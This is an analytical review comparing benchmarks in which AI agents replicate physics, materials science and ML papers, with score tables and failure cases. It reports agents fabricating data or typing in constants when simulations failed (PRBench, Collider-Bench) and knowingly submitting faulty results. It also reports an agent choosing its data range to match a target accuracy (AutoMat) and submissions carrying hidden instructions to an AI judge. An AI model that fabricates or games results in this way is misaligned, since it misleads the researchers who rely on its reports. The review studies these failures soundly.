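Comparing the 18 ML tasks in ReplicationBench with the other 93 could help show whether ML is easier for agents. This could be a better test than comparing separate benchmarks such as PaperBench, because all the tasks in ReplicationBench have the same scaffold, time limit and kind of grading. Differences in how researchers built the tests would therefore matter much less.

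Several of these tasks resemble ordinary ML research. Seven come from the paper on AstroM3, a model that combines different kinds of astronomical data, such as stars' spectra and measurements of their brightness. The agent has to train classifiers with and without CLIP, a method for teaching a model which pieces of data belong together, and measure how accuracy changes with only 10% of the training data. Another paper's tasks include compressing X-ray observations with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns a shorter description of its input. If familiarity with ML code matters a lot, agents should do better on these tasks than on others of similar difficulty.

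Whether they do is unknown, because Ye and colleagues count the tasks in each category but do not give scores by category. A simple average would not settle it either. The AstroM3 tasks have an average difficulty rating of 5.4, well above the 4.1 for the benchmark as a whole, so agents could be relatively good at ML and still score lower on them. The group is also small. With a success rate of 20%, the standard error for 18 independent tasks is

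√(0.2 × 0.8 / 18) ≈ 0.094,

or about nine percentage points, and tasks from the same paper are not really independent. Only a very large advantage for ML would stand out.

Shi and colleagues have published the records of almost 800,000 runs across their 54 benchmarks, including the runs on the astrophysics tasks. Other researchers could sort these tasks by type and compare ML tasks with others of the same difficulty.

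## Replicating particle physics, general physics and materials science papers

The astrophysics tasks that Ye and colleagues built mostly start from existing data. But in much of physics and materials science, a paper's numbers come from a simulation, so an agent has to write or set up the simulation before it can analyse anything. Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents can do this: PRBench for general physics, Collider-Bench for particle physics and AutoMat for materials science.

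### PRBench: general physics

More than 20 research groups at Peking University's School of Physics contributed the papers behind PRBench's 30 tasks. Qiu and colleagues count 11 subfields but list 13, including quantum optics and plasma physics. Each paper had to get its main results from a substantial computation that takes at most a few hours, and had to describe its method in enough detail to follow without other sources. Physicists reproduced every paper to obtain reference code and data, and another expert checked each task.

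The agent receives the full paper and a list of the data files it has to produce. It must write the code from scratch, within a time limit that ranges from 13 minutes to six hours. A grading agent then compares its work with the reference and calculates

overall score = 0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness.

The method score measures whether the agent identified the right formulas and algorithms, and the code score measures whether its program implements them faithfully. The data score measures how closely the agent's numbers match the reference. Completeness, labeled "instruction following" in the results, measures whether the agent produced everything the task required.

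| Model and scaffold | Instructions | Method | Code | Data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 92% | 78% | 43% | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 90% | 72% | 36% | 16% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 81% | 62% | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in OpenCode | 84% | 63% | 19% | 9% | 19% |
| Minimax 2.7 in OpenCode | 86% | 56% | 16% | 10% | 18% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 67% | 51% | 19% | 11% | 18% |

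Qiu and colleagues also report an "end-to-end callback rate", the share of tasks on which an agent scores above 0.9 on all four measures. It was 0% for every agent, even with three attempts per task. This test is strict, since an agent with perfect data would still fail if the grader gave its code 0.85. But average data scores were 21% or less, so most attempts were far below the threshold. Newer agents show a similar gap on the engineering and science tasks in *PaperBenchX*, where they average 49% partial credit but complete only 8.6% of the tasks.

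### Describing a method and obtaining its numbers

The best agent on PRBench scored 78% for understanding the method but only 21% for the data. Part of this gap comes from the grading. The agent has the paper and can get credit for the method by restating the right equations, which takes less understanding than using them. Language models also do better when the result is a derivation. In *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five models reproduced between 49% and 68% of a set of published theoretical physics derivations correctly from start to finish. The comparison with PRBench is rough because the models and the grading differ.

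Many of the errors agents made in PRBench were small. In one condensed matter task, the agent's program had the right structure but lacked a factor of *i*, the square root of −1, and every value it calculated came out as "not a number". In a task on ultrashort laser pulses, the agent forgot to reorder its data before a Fourier transform. This moved the pulse 500 femtoseconds from its correct position, so the time window specified in the task was almost empty. Anyone who writes numerical code could make these mistakes, and knowing more physics would not have prevented them.

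Other errors were failures of scientific judgement. To calculate the structure of an atomic nucleus, one agent had to find a force field and a set of particle states that are consistent with each other, because the protons and neutrons create the field they move in. It used a fixed field instead. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV. A nuclear physicist would know that these energies depend on making the field and the states consistent, which the agent had not done.

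In a task on the strong nuclear force, the paper's equations used the quark mass. The agent switched to a parameter called κ, which modern software for such calculations uses, and later took the paper's symbol *k*, which stood for the string tension, to mean κ. Familiarity with current code was a disadvantage here. Qiu and colleagues saw the same tendency when papers left out details such as the starting point of a calculation. Agents used the most common choice without checking whether it suited the problem.

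Most of these mistakes produced no error message, and agents rarely tested their programs on a simple case with a known answer. Some agents made up data when a simulation failed. One agent had to implement the density matrix renormalisation group, a method that makes large quantum systems manageable by keeping only their most important states. Its program skipped the main stage of the calculation, and its plotting scripts drew decay curves from constants the agent typed in. Some of the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

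Qiu and colleagues do not count each kind of error, and they note that several kinds often appear in the same attempt. The component scores do not separate them either, because a wrong approximation and a programming mistake both lower the code and data scores. PRBench therefore shows that agents lost most of their points in going from the description to the numerical results, but not how much of that loss came from poor physics.

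### Collider-Bench: recasting a search for new particles

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider look for new particles largely by counting collisions. A search paper specifies which collisions to count, estimates how many of them known physics would produce, and compares this with the number observed. It usually considers only a few hypothetical particles, but physicists can reuse the search to test for a different one, which is called recasting. They simulate collisions that would produce the new particle, apply the paper's selection rules, and calculate how many such collisions physicists should have counted in the original search if the particle exists.

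Researchers outside the experiment have to do this with public software, because they usually can't access the collaboration's detailed detector simulation or its analysis code. They first simulate a particle that the paper already covers and check whether they get the published numbers. Collider-Bench tests this step, which Faroughy and colleagues call the hardest part of a recast.

The ten tasks come from four searches by the CMS collaboration for supersymmetric particles, hypothetical partners of the known ones. One task concerns pairs of gluinos, the partners of gluons, each nearly 1,900 times as heavy as a proton. A typical solution has five steps:

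1. A program called MadGraph simulates proton collisions that produce the new particles.
2. Pythia simulates how the quarks and gluons from each collision turn into sprays of ordinary particles.
3. Delphes approximates what the detector would record.
4. The agent's own script applies the paper's selection rules. One rule, for example, requires a photon with more than 100 GeV of momentum at right angles to the beam, and rejects the event if the photon points almost exactly towards or away from the missing momentum (the imbalance left by particles that escape undetected).
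5. The script sorts the remaining events into the paper's histogram bins and scales the counts to the size of the real dataset.

For bin *k*, the last step amounts to

*y*ₖ ≈ *L* × σ × β × (*n*ₖ/*n*),

where *L* is the amount of collision data, σ is the cross section (a measure of how often collisions produce the particles), β is the fraction of them that decay in the required way, and *n*ₖ is the number of the *n* simulated events that end up in the bin. The CMS dataset contains 35.9 inverse femtobarns, which means that a process with a cross section of one femtobarn should occur about 36 times. If all of these particles decayed in the required way and 5% of the simulated events landed in a bin, the agent should report about 1.8 events.

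The grader compares the agent's histogram with the hidden reference values *y*\*ₖ by calculating

*d* = √[Σ(*y*ₖ − *y*\*ₖ)² / Σ(*y*\*ₖ)²].

A perfect histogram has an error *d* of 0, an empty one has an error of 1, and one with every count a third too high has an error of about 0.33. Faroughy and colleagues use 0.33 as their pass mark because it was the largest error on any task when a physicist worked with Claude Opus 4.7.

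Each of six agents attempted every task three times without human help, with 2.5 hours per attempt and 128 processor cores. The table shows the number of tasks on which each agent's average error was below 0.33, first for the full histogram and then for its shape alone, with both histograms scaled to the same total.

| Model and scaffold | Full histogram | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
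| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4 in ForgeCode | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

One bad attempt can push an average above the limit, so the agents did better than this on some individual runs. But no agent reliably matched the supervised work.

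### Which part of the recast failed

Agents were much better at predicting the shape than the total number of events. On one photon task, Opus 4.7 had an average shape error of only 0.04 but a full error of 11.3, so it must have predicted roughly twelve times as many events as it should have. It had simulated and selected the events well but scaled them wrongly. On a task about partners of the top quark, by contrast, GPT-5.5's shape error was 0.68, nearly as large as its full error of 0.71, which suggests that the mistake was in the simulation or the selection rules.

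This shows where in the calculation an error occurred but not why. Some agents made physics mistakes by looking up the cross section for the wrong process or particle mass, or by mixing incompatible conventions. Others made an ordinary programming mistake, calculating the rate but not applying it to the histogram. Both kinds of mistake change the total but not the shape, and Faroughy and colleagues do not report how common each was.

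In the supervised runs, Opus 4.7 also wrote most of the code, while the physicist chose the next step, checked whether results were plausible and decided questions such as which cross section to use. With this help, every task had an error of 0.33 or less. Working alone, the same model achieved that on average for only two tasks. Scientific judgement probably explains much of the difference, but the supervised procedure also included comparing the results with the reference values, which the agents working alone never saw. This comparison makes mistakes much easier to find, for example by showing that a total is twelve times too high.

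GPT-5.5 could partly make up for missing specialist software. When Faroughy and colleagues took Delphes away, it wrote its own simplified detector simulation in Python and scored about as well as before on several tasks. Its scores fell clearly on the tasks from one of the photon searches, which seem to depend more on a realistic detector.

The researchers also had a language model check where the submitted numbers came from. Of 364 runs, it judged 87% to be genuine attempts and 6% to be fabricated, and another 6% had no valid result. Most of the fabrication came from Haiku 4.5, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had almost none. A genuine attempt could still submit numbers that the agent knew to be wrong. In one run, Opus 4.7 noticed that its detector simulation treated an invisible particle as visible and fixed the error, but the new simulation did not finish in time, so it submitted results from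 the faulty version.

### AutoMat: claims from materials science

Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built AutoMat from 85 claims in ten papers. The papers' authors supplied files and explained how to reproduce the results. Experts turned this into a step-by-step procedure for each claim, but the agent does not see these procedures. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026), a newer materials benchmark, reports that at least 31 of AutoMat's claims come from a single paper, so AutoMat's results depend heavily on that paper.

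The agent receives the claim, the paper and any available files, and has up to 72 hours on as many as 96 processor cores. Two common simulation programs, Quantum ESPRESSO and LAMMPS, are already installed. Another language model compares the agent's work with the hidden procedure and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as success. Because the claim often includes the number to reproduce, this evaluator has to judge how the agent obtained it. When experts scored 40 of the runs, they disagreed with the evaluator about success in only two, both of which it had marked as failures.

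Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding on 53% of the claims, and Codex with GPT-5.4 did worst, succeeding on 23%. Success rates depended heavily on the type of task. When the agent had the code, trained models or data that the original work depended on, they ranged from 37% to 71%. When it had to work mainly from the paper, they were close to zero for every agent except Claude Code with Opus. Even for interpreting finished simulation output, success rates were only 36% to 45%.

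The evaluator also labelled the causes of failure. The table shows the four most informative labels as a share of all runs. A run can have several labels.

| Model and scaffold | Incomplete procedure | Departure from the method | Execution failure | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 47% | 19% | 14% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 52% | 31% | 29% | 9% |
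| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in AutoMat's own scaffold | 59% | 29% | 40% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 41% | 32% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 66% | 20% | 16% | 6% |

Execution failures, such as running out of memory, are mostly programming and computing problems. Departures from the method, such as wrong units and unsuitable approximations, are closer to errors of scientific judgement. The most common label, incomplete procedure, does not clearly fit either category. An agent might skip a step because it lacks the physics knowledge to recognise that the step is required, or because it stopped early.

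The labels are also unreliable for individual runs. The evaluator and the experts chose exactly the same labels for only 48% of a sample of 73 runs. Huang and colleagues explain that any of the first three labels is defensible when an agent stops because a file is missing. AutoMat therefore cannot provide a reliable percentage for failures of judgement.

Its case studies are more informative. One claim concerned extra bromine atoms moving through a crystal. The agent correctly recognised that the supplied files described a different process, in which a bromine atom is missing, and that it would have to build the right structures itself. This took some knowledge of the field. The agent then stopped after less than nine minutes, partly because it thought the calculation would need too much compute.

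Another agent needed pseudopotentials, files that stand in for an atom's nucleus and inner electrons so that quantum calculations need less computing. It chose the right type, but because the bromine file was version 1.4, it assumed that the caesium and lead files had to be too. It actually needed version 1, and since version 1.4 of those files did not exist, it concluded that the task was impossible. The agent made no mistake in the chemistry, and checking the list of available files would have solved the problem.

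In a third example, from an ML study of metal alloys, the agent matched the paper's result by a flawed method. The paper reported that a neural network reached an accuracy of about 0.89 on alloys within a certain temperature range. The agent did not know which of the 35 input columns held the temperature. It picked the wrong one, tried several ranges and kept the range that brought the accuracy closest to 0.89. The result was 0.8894, and the evaluator counted the run as a success. The code worked, but the agent had chosen its data to fit the answer, so it had not tested the claim about temperature.

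Huang and colleagues also had Opus 4.6 read each paper and its files without running anything. The evaluator gave the model 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claims but 3.83 for finding the right parameters. For 28 of the 85 claims, the model understood the claim well but scored low on the method and parameters needed to reproduce it. The gap resembles the one in PRBench, though here it appears before the agent has written any code. At least some of the gap must therefore come from details the agent could not recover by reading, rather than from programming errors.

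### Separating scientific errors from software errors

CompMat-Bench covers newer models and separates the causes more clearly. Its 94 tasks are single steps from 15 published studies, such as preparing the input for a simulation or analysing the output. The agents work from written instructions instead of the papers, so the tasks are easier than a full replication. In eight longer workflows, an agent must carry out three or four connected steps and run the simulations itself. The instructions come in a full version and a reduced version that omits some guidance on methods.

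With full instructions, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92 of the 94 single tasks. The table shows results for the agents that the researchers tested under all four conditions, on only the 52 single tasks where the two versions of the instructions differ.

| Model | Single tasks, full | Single tasks, reduced | Workflows, full | Workflows, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50 of 52 | 49 of 52 | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
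| Gemini 4 Argon | 49 of 52 | 49 of 52 | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 of 52 | 46 of 52 | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 of 52 | 43 of 52 | 19 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 34 of 52 | 31 of 52 | 16 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 of 52 | 28 of 52 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 32 of 52 | 31 of 52 | 13 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

The strongest agents hardly needed the extra guidance for a single step, so they evidently knew most of the standard methods. They made more mistakes when they had to plan a whole workflow without it. A drop from 24 to 21 is weak evidence on its own, because there were only eight workflows, each run three times, but six of the seven agents did worse when they planned whole workflows without the guidance.

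Zhang, Felix and colleagues classified the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Of the 50 failed workflow runs, the agent made a wrong physical choice in 16, implemented a correct choice wrongly in 22, and ran out of time in 11. No run failed because the agent misused the software. In the single tasks, all 18 software errors occurred where the agent had to write input files without being able to run the program. An agent that can run a simulation sees the error message and corrects the file, but it gets no such message when it chooses the wrong physics.

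Agents also missed warning signs in their own output. In a workflow on a magnetic crystal, nine of the 15 failed runs used unsuitable settings for an intermediate calculation. The error was visible in the output, usually as a quantity four to eight times as large as in the successful runs. The agents continued anyway, and the magnetic interaction strengths they calculated in the next step were off by as much as 116%. In another task, four agents left out the weak attraction that holds two atomic layers together. The software leaves it out by default, so a researcher has to know to switch it on.

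Some of the 22 implementation errors could still be either programming or scientific mistakes. A wrong sign in an equation, for example, may be a typing slip or a misunderstanding. Agents show similar weaknesses when they do physics research without a paper to follow. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) set 56 such tasks, and no agent succeeded in more than 46 of its 168 attempts. Physicists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's attempts found that its main problems were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, rather than gaps in its knowledge of physics or errors in execution.

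## Reproducing papers that need specialist scientific software

In materials science, the strongest agents now run the usual simulation programs with few problems. *PaperBenchX*, which UniPat AI released in October 2026, tests agents on much more varied software. In each of its 93 tasks, an agent must reproduce a key experiment from a different published paper, usually in a simulator that researchers in the field use. The tasks cover 12 research areas and 10 software environments.

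| Research areas | Tasks | Examples of software |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency engineering: antennas, scattering surfaces and filters (3 areas) | 21 | Ansys HFSS |
| Photonics and optics: devices that guide or shape light (5 areas) | 49 | Meep, Ansys Lumerical |
| Chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics (4 areas) | 23 | PySCF, Quantum ESPRESSO, AutoDock Vina, Habitat |

Of the 93 tasks, 70 concern radio waves or light, so the overall scores mostly measure how well agents simulate antennas and optical devices. No category covers conventional ML. The closest is robotics, with about half a dozen tasks, including ones on Octo and RT-1-X, two neural networks that control robot arms.

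UniPat AI argues that outside ML, the software environment is part of the scientific problem. Someone who simulates an antenna has to specify where the signal enters, how finely to divide the metal and the surrounding air, and what happens at the edges of the simulated space, all of which involve physics. 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, points out that a badly chosen resolution or solver tolerance can make working code return completely wrong numbers.

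For each task, a specialist chose a claim from the paper, wrote a private solution and ran it twice, the second time on a clean system. Two other experts then reviewed the task. The work took more than 1,000 hours, or roughly ten per task. A low score is therefore unlikely to mean that the experiment was impossible with the software and time provided.

### A diffraction grating, from paper to score

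One of the 12 public tasks comes from a 2018 paper on diffraction gratings. The grating is a stack of six thin layers with narrow air slots cut through it. At certain wavelengths, the layers trap light and guide it sideways briefly before it leaks out. This is called a guided-mode resonance, and it appears as a sharp feature in the spectrum of reflected light. The agent has to reproduce these resonances with Meep, a free program that divides space into a grid and calculates how the electric and magnetic fields change over time.

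The agent receives the paper, an addendum on the required measurements, a computer environment with Meep installed and a starter package to edit. It has seven hours and eight processor cores. It must simulate five structures: a control without slots, and gratings with slots 30, 50, 70 and 150 nanometres wide.

To find out how much light a grating reflects, the agent also needs a reference simulation without the grating, which gives the incoming power. Dividing the reflected power by the incoming power at each wavelength gives the spectrum. The agent then has to identify each resonance and work out how long it holds the light. Physicists describe this with the quality factor *Q*, which they can obtain in two ways. If a resonance has frequency *f* and its feature in the spectrum has width Δ*f*, then

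*Q* ≈ *f*/Δ*f*.

Alternatively, a pulse of light can be left to die away inside the grating. The trapped energy falls in proportion to

e^(−2π*ft*/*Q*),

so the speed of the decay also gives *Q*. The agent has to provide both kinds of evidence, because an error in fitting the spectrum is unlikely to produce the same error in the decay. It must also repeat calculations with finer settings to show that the result does not depend on the grid. If a resonance is missing or overlaps with another, the agent has to report it as unresolved and may not fill in the paper's value.

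The agent submits a package with all its code and a script called reproduce.sh that runs the whole experiment. The evaluation software restores only this package to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the script without internet access. It scores the new output against a rubric that the agent has never seen.

The rubric has three kinds of items. Modelling items cover the simulated system, such as whether the grating has six layers and full-depth slots. Execution items cover whether the required Meep simulations ran and left raw data and logs. Validation items cover whether the numbers support the claim. For the grating, the reflected and transmitted power should add up correctly, and the two ways of measuring the resonance should agree.

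If item *i* has weight *wᵢ* and the agent's score on it is *sᵢ*, between 0 and 1, the score for the task is

*R* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*, with Σ *wᵢ* = 1.

The task counts as fully reproduced if *R* is above 0.9. The median task has 38 items, so an agent can miss a few minor ones and still pass. But the published averages imply that validation carries roughly two thirds of the weight. An agent with full marks for modelling and execution would then still need more than 85% of the validation credit, so a simulation that runs perfectly but gets the main numbers wrong would not pass.

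### What a clean rerun catches

An agent's folder may contain results that its final code does not produce, either because a file is left over from an earlier attempt or because the agent changed the code after its last complete run. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the second mistake in a task comparing three antenna designs, according to the technology journalist 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*. After its last full run, it corrected a port, where the signal enters the antenna, that pointed the wrong way, then submitted the package without testing the whole workflow again. It had also left out a square in one of the formulas. The agent scored 13.2% overall and zero for validation.

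UniPat AI requires a trail of evidence for each result, because an agent could pass a check that only reran its code by submitting a script that writes the paper's numbers into a new file. To get credit for a reported quantity, the agent must provide the raw simulator output and the analysis that produced the quantity from it. To show that a simulation converged (settled on a stable answer), it must provide the convergence record. As 量子位 explains, an agent's own statement that it reproduced the result never counts as evidence.

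PaperBench already reran ML submissions in a clean environment, as the software company Weights & Biases describes in *OpenAI's new research agent benchmark Paperbench*. *PaperBenchX* nevertheless lists PaperBench as not verifying by rerunning in its comparison of benchmarks. The two benchmarks probably differ mainly in how strictly they require results from the rerun before giving credit.

A clean rerun also doesn't guarantee that a result is scientifically sound. An agent could adjust a dimension until the simulation gives the published number. One agent in AutoMat did something similar with the temperature range for metal alloys. The modelling items offer some protection, because an agent that changes a specified dimension should lose credit.

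The grading is also hard to check from outside. Programs check details such as units and numerical tolerances, but GPT-5.6 Sol makes every judgement that requires scientific interpretation. The ten agents it grades include GPT-5.6 Sol itself and GPT-6 Astra, from the same company. Using one judge keeps the standard consistent, but any bias it has toward certain kinds of work affects the whole ranking. UniPat AI tested the grading on deliberately corrupted submissions, including some with hidden instructions to the judge, but reports no comparison with human grades on the agents' actual work.

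UniPat AI keeps the other 81 tasks private so that future models cannot train on them. Three of the public tasks require Ansys HFSS, so only people with a licence for that software can repeat the test, though anyone can read the instructions and scoring rules.

### Much partial credit, few complete reproductions

The table shows results for all ten agents. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, and the others ran in Claude Code. All used the highest available reasoning setting.

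| Model | Partial score | Full reproductions | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 of 93 | 73% | 69% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 of 93 | 71% | 70% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11 of 93 | 72% | 69% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 of 93 | 70% | 71% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 of 93 | 67% | 67% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7 of 93 | 62% | 61% | 42% |
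| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8% | 5 of 93 | 64% | 61% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5% | 7 of 93 | 60% | 58% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 7 of 93 | 51% | 52% | 37% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 of 93 | 37% | 41% | 20% |
| Average | 49.3% | 8 of 93 | 63% | 62% | 43% |

GPT-6 Astra achieved 13 full reproductions, a rate of 14.0%. Its lead over the two Fable models is too small to mean much, since there is only one result per agent and task. The Fable scores also include work by Claude Opus 5, which did the tasks the Fable models refused (11.8% for Fable 5.1 and 14.0% for Fable 5). All these models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer agents may well do better.

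No agent completed 71 of the 93 tasks. The 80 full reproductions were spread over the other 22. Eleven of those had at most two full reproductions each, so at least 58 of the 110 attempts at the remaining 11 succeeded. Success therefore depended heavily on the paper, and even many of the weaker agents could manage a small group of the tasks.

Validation items also reward getting the right numbers, and an error in the model can make those numbers wrong even if the analysis is flawless. The low validation scores therefore do not show that agents are bad at checking results. But even among the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, the average validation score was 58%, and only 53 attempts were full reproductions.

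Taking more turns (rounds of action and response) did not clearly improve scores. GPT-6 Astra averaged 349 turns per task, while Fable 5.1 averaged 113 and scored almost the same. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 373 turns and did much worse than both. UniPat AI suggests that early decisions matter more, because hours of computing are wasted if the simulated object is wrong. In a sample of 200 attempts by four models, Fable 5 spent 37.1% of its working time on reconstructing the experiment and writing code, the largest share of the four. This is consistent with UniPat AI's explanation, but evidence from one model is not enough to establish it.

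### Working simulations of the wrong device

The attempts that UniPat AI describes in detail show how an agent can operate a simulator competently and still fail. In one task, the agent has to model eight small antennas inside a smartphone. The antennas should work at the same time without interfering with each other, and four of them should accept most of the incoming signal at around 3.45 GHz instead of reflecting it.

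HFSS calculates the fields in such a model by dividing the space into small tetrahedra. It refines this mesh in several passes until the results hardly change. Claude Opus 5 used more than half a million tetrahedra for each of its two models, and the results changed by less than 0.01 between the last passes. By this measure, the software had solved the equations accurately, but the antennas reflected the wrong amount of signal at the target frequency and had the wrong efficiency. The agent scored 41.3%.

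GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% on the same task with fewer than half as many turns. It too got the simulations to run and reproduced some secondary results, such as the isolation between antennas, but its main numbers were also wrong. The agent had copied an important length from the paper into its list of parameters but never used it in the model. A convergence check cannot catch this kind of mistake, because HFSS can solve an incorrect antenna model as accurately as a correct one.

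Another task concerns a coupler, a component that carries light onto a chip. The agent has to run 39 variants in Lumerical, a commercial optics simulator, to show that the coupler works for both polarisations of light. Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra all received full credit for execution, so they could use the software. But GPT-6 Astra got only 41.9% for validation. In one of its simulations, the coupling for one polarisation was 0.047, where 1 would mean that all the light got across. Kimi K3 earned the most modelling credit, 83.6%, but one of its calculations returned "not a number". UniPat AI recommends testing one case of each kind before running the whole set.

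Some other submissions failed because their evidence was unusable. They relied on saved results that prevented a proper rerun, used information they should not have had, or ended before there was anything to grade. UniPat AI's examples show that an agent can still make scientific mistakes after mastering the software. UniPat AI does not report how common each problem was, so the share of lost points due to these mistakes is unknown.

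### How far the software explains the differences between areas

Average partial scores range from 34% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84% for computational materials science. The other areas together average about 48%, which is much closer to the score for filters than to the score for materials science.

This spread does not support a simple version of UniPat AI's claim, in which papers are hard because they need specialist software. The public materials science task uses Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates how electrons behave in solids and is no less specialised than HFSS. The public biology task needs only ordinary scientific Python, and the public robotics task uses a vision-language model, an AI that handles images and text. If unfamiliar software were the main obstacle, biology and robotics should have higher averages than materials science, but both areas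 have lower ones.

A more likely reason for the high score in materials science is that the calculations are standard ones, such as the energy levels of electrons in molybdenum disulphide and the surface energy of aluminium. The molybdenum disulphide calculation comes from a database project that processed large numbers of materials in much the same way, so an agent has relatively little to guess about the method. Agents do not always score this well in materials science. On AutoMat, where Quantum ESPRESSO was also available, the best agent succeeded on only 53% of the claims, although it was an older model.

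Small errors matter more in a filter because its behaviour depends on its exact shape. In a simple resonator, the frequency is inversely proportional to the length, so a part that is 2% too long lowers a 10 GHz resonance by about 0.2 GHz. That can be enough to move a narrow filter off its target. The simulations also need more computation. The public filter task allows 48 hours on 32 processor cores, while the materials task allows seven hours on eight cores. If a single run takes hours, an agent has fewer chances to find and correct a mistake.

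The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that specialist software matters because using it correctly can require knowledge of the science. An agent that points an antenna port the wrong way in the simulator HFSS may have misunderstood the software, antennas or both. Likewise, an agent that selects the wrong pattern of light in an optical simulator may have misunderstood the software, the optics or both. General programming skill helps an agent run a simulation, but may not help it notice that it has simulated a different device from the one in the paper.

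Comparing areas can't show much more about the software's effect. The averages for filters and for materials science rest on about five papers each, so one unusually hard paper could shift either by around ten points. The areas also differ in more than their software. A better test would have agents simulate the same optical device in both Meep and Lumerical, with the same instructions and rubric. A large gap in scores would suggest that the software was responsible.

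## Whether agents find machine learning papers easier or harder

None of the research areas in *PaperBenchX* is conventional ML, so comparing ML with other fields requires separate benchmarks. The usual one for ML is PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025.

### The machine learning benchmarks

In PaperBench, the agent has to rebuild the main experiments of one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading ML conference. It receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, about 416 per paper. Some are met by code that looks correct, others by evidence that the code ran, and the rest by output that matches the published results. An agent can therefore earn partial credit without reproducing any results.

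Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in 2025 with an average of 21.0%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. A second scaffold, which kept agents from stopping early, raised o1 to 24.4% but lowered Claude to 16.1%. With 36 hours instead of 12, o1 reached 26.0%. These models are far behind current ones, and later runs of the benchmark are hard to compare with the original. For example, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gave agents 24 hours and a different graphics processor (GPU), and replaced the original judge, o3-mini, with GPT-5.4. A full evaluation with that judge costs about $832, which discourages repeated runs.

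SA-Bench, which Hu and colleagues released in August 2026, covers 30 papers from three ML conferences in 2025. It breaks them into 1,491 claims about the implementation, such as the value of a setting or the order of two steps. The judge reads the agent's code and scores each claim from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The best of 12 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a paper-to-code scaffold called PaperCoder, averaged 0.301. About 39% of all scores were 0.

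ReproBridge-Bench is the largest ML test of rerunning. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave agents the released code of 36 ICML 2026 papers and asked for 1,029 measurements from the papers' main tables. Claude Opus 5 got 89.2% of them right, and the weakest of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 67.6%.

### Scores from different fields

The table shows the best agent's score on each benchmark in its original test or, for CORE-Bench, in a corrected version. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

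| Benchmark | Field | Date | Model and scaffold | Score and unit | Authors' code | Results masked | Time limit and hardware | Paper selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReproBridge-Bench, Wang and colleagues | ML | Nov 2026 | Claude Opus 5; scaffold varies by vendor | 89.2% of tasks | Yes | No | 24 h per paper; 8 H100 GPUs | ICML 2026; results that people had reproduced |
| CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues | Computer science, medicine, social science | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent | 100% of papers | Yes | Paper not supplied | 5 h; one GPU for some tasks | Code known to run in 45 min |
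| SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues | Social science | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 93.4% of tasks; 78.0% of papers | Yes | Paper not supplied | – | Results identical in three manual runs |
| AutoMat, Huang and colleagues | Materials science | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 53% of claims | For some claims | No | 72 h; up to 96 cores | Authors helped |
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | ML | Apr 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a basic scaffold | 21.0% of rubric credit | No | No | 12 h; one A10 GPU | ICML 2024 |
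| SA-Bench, Hu and colleagues | ML | Aug 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in PaperCoder | 0.301 points per claim | No | – | Code not run | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2025 |
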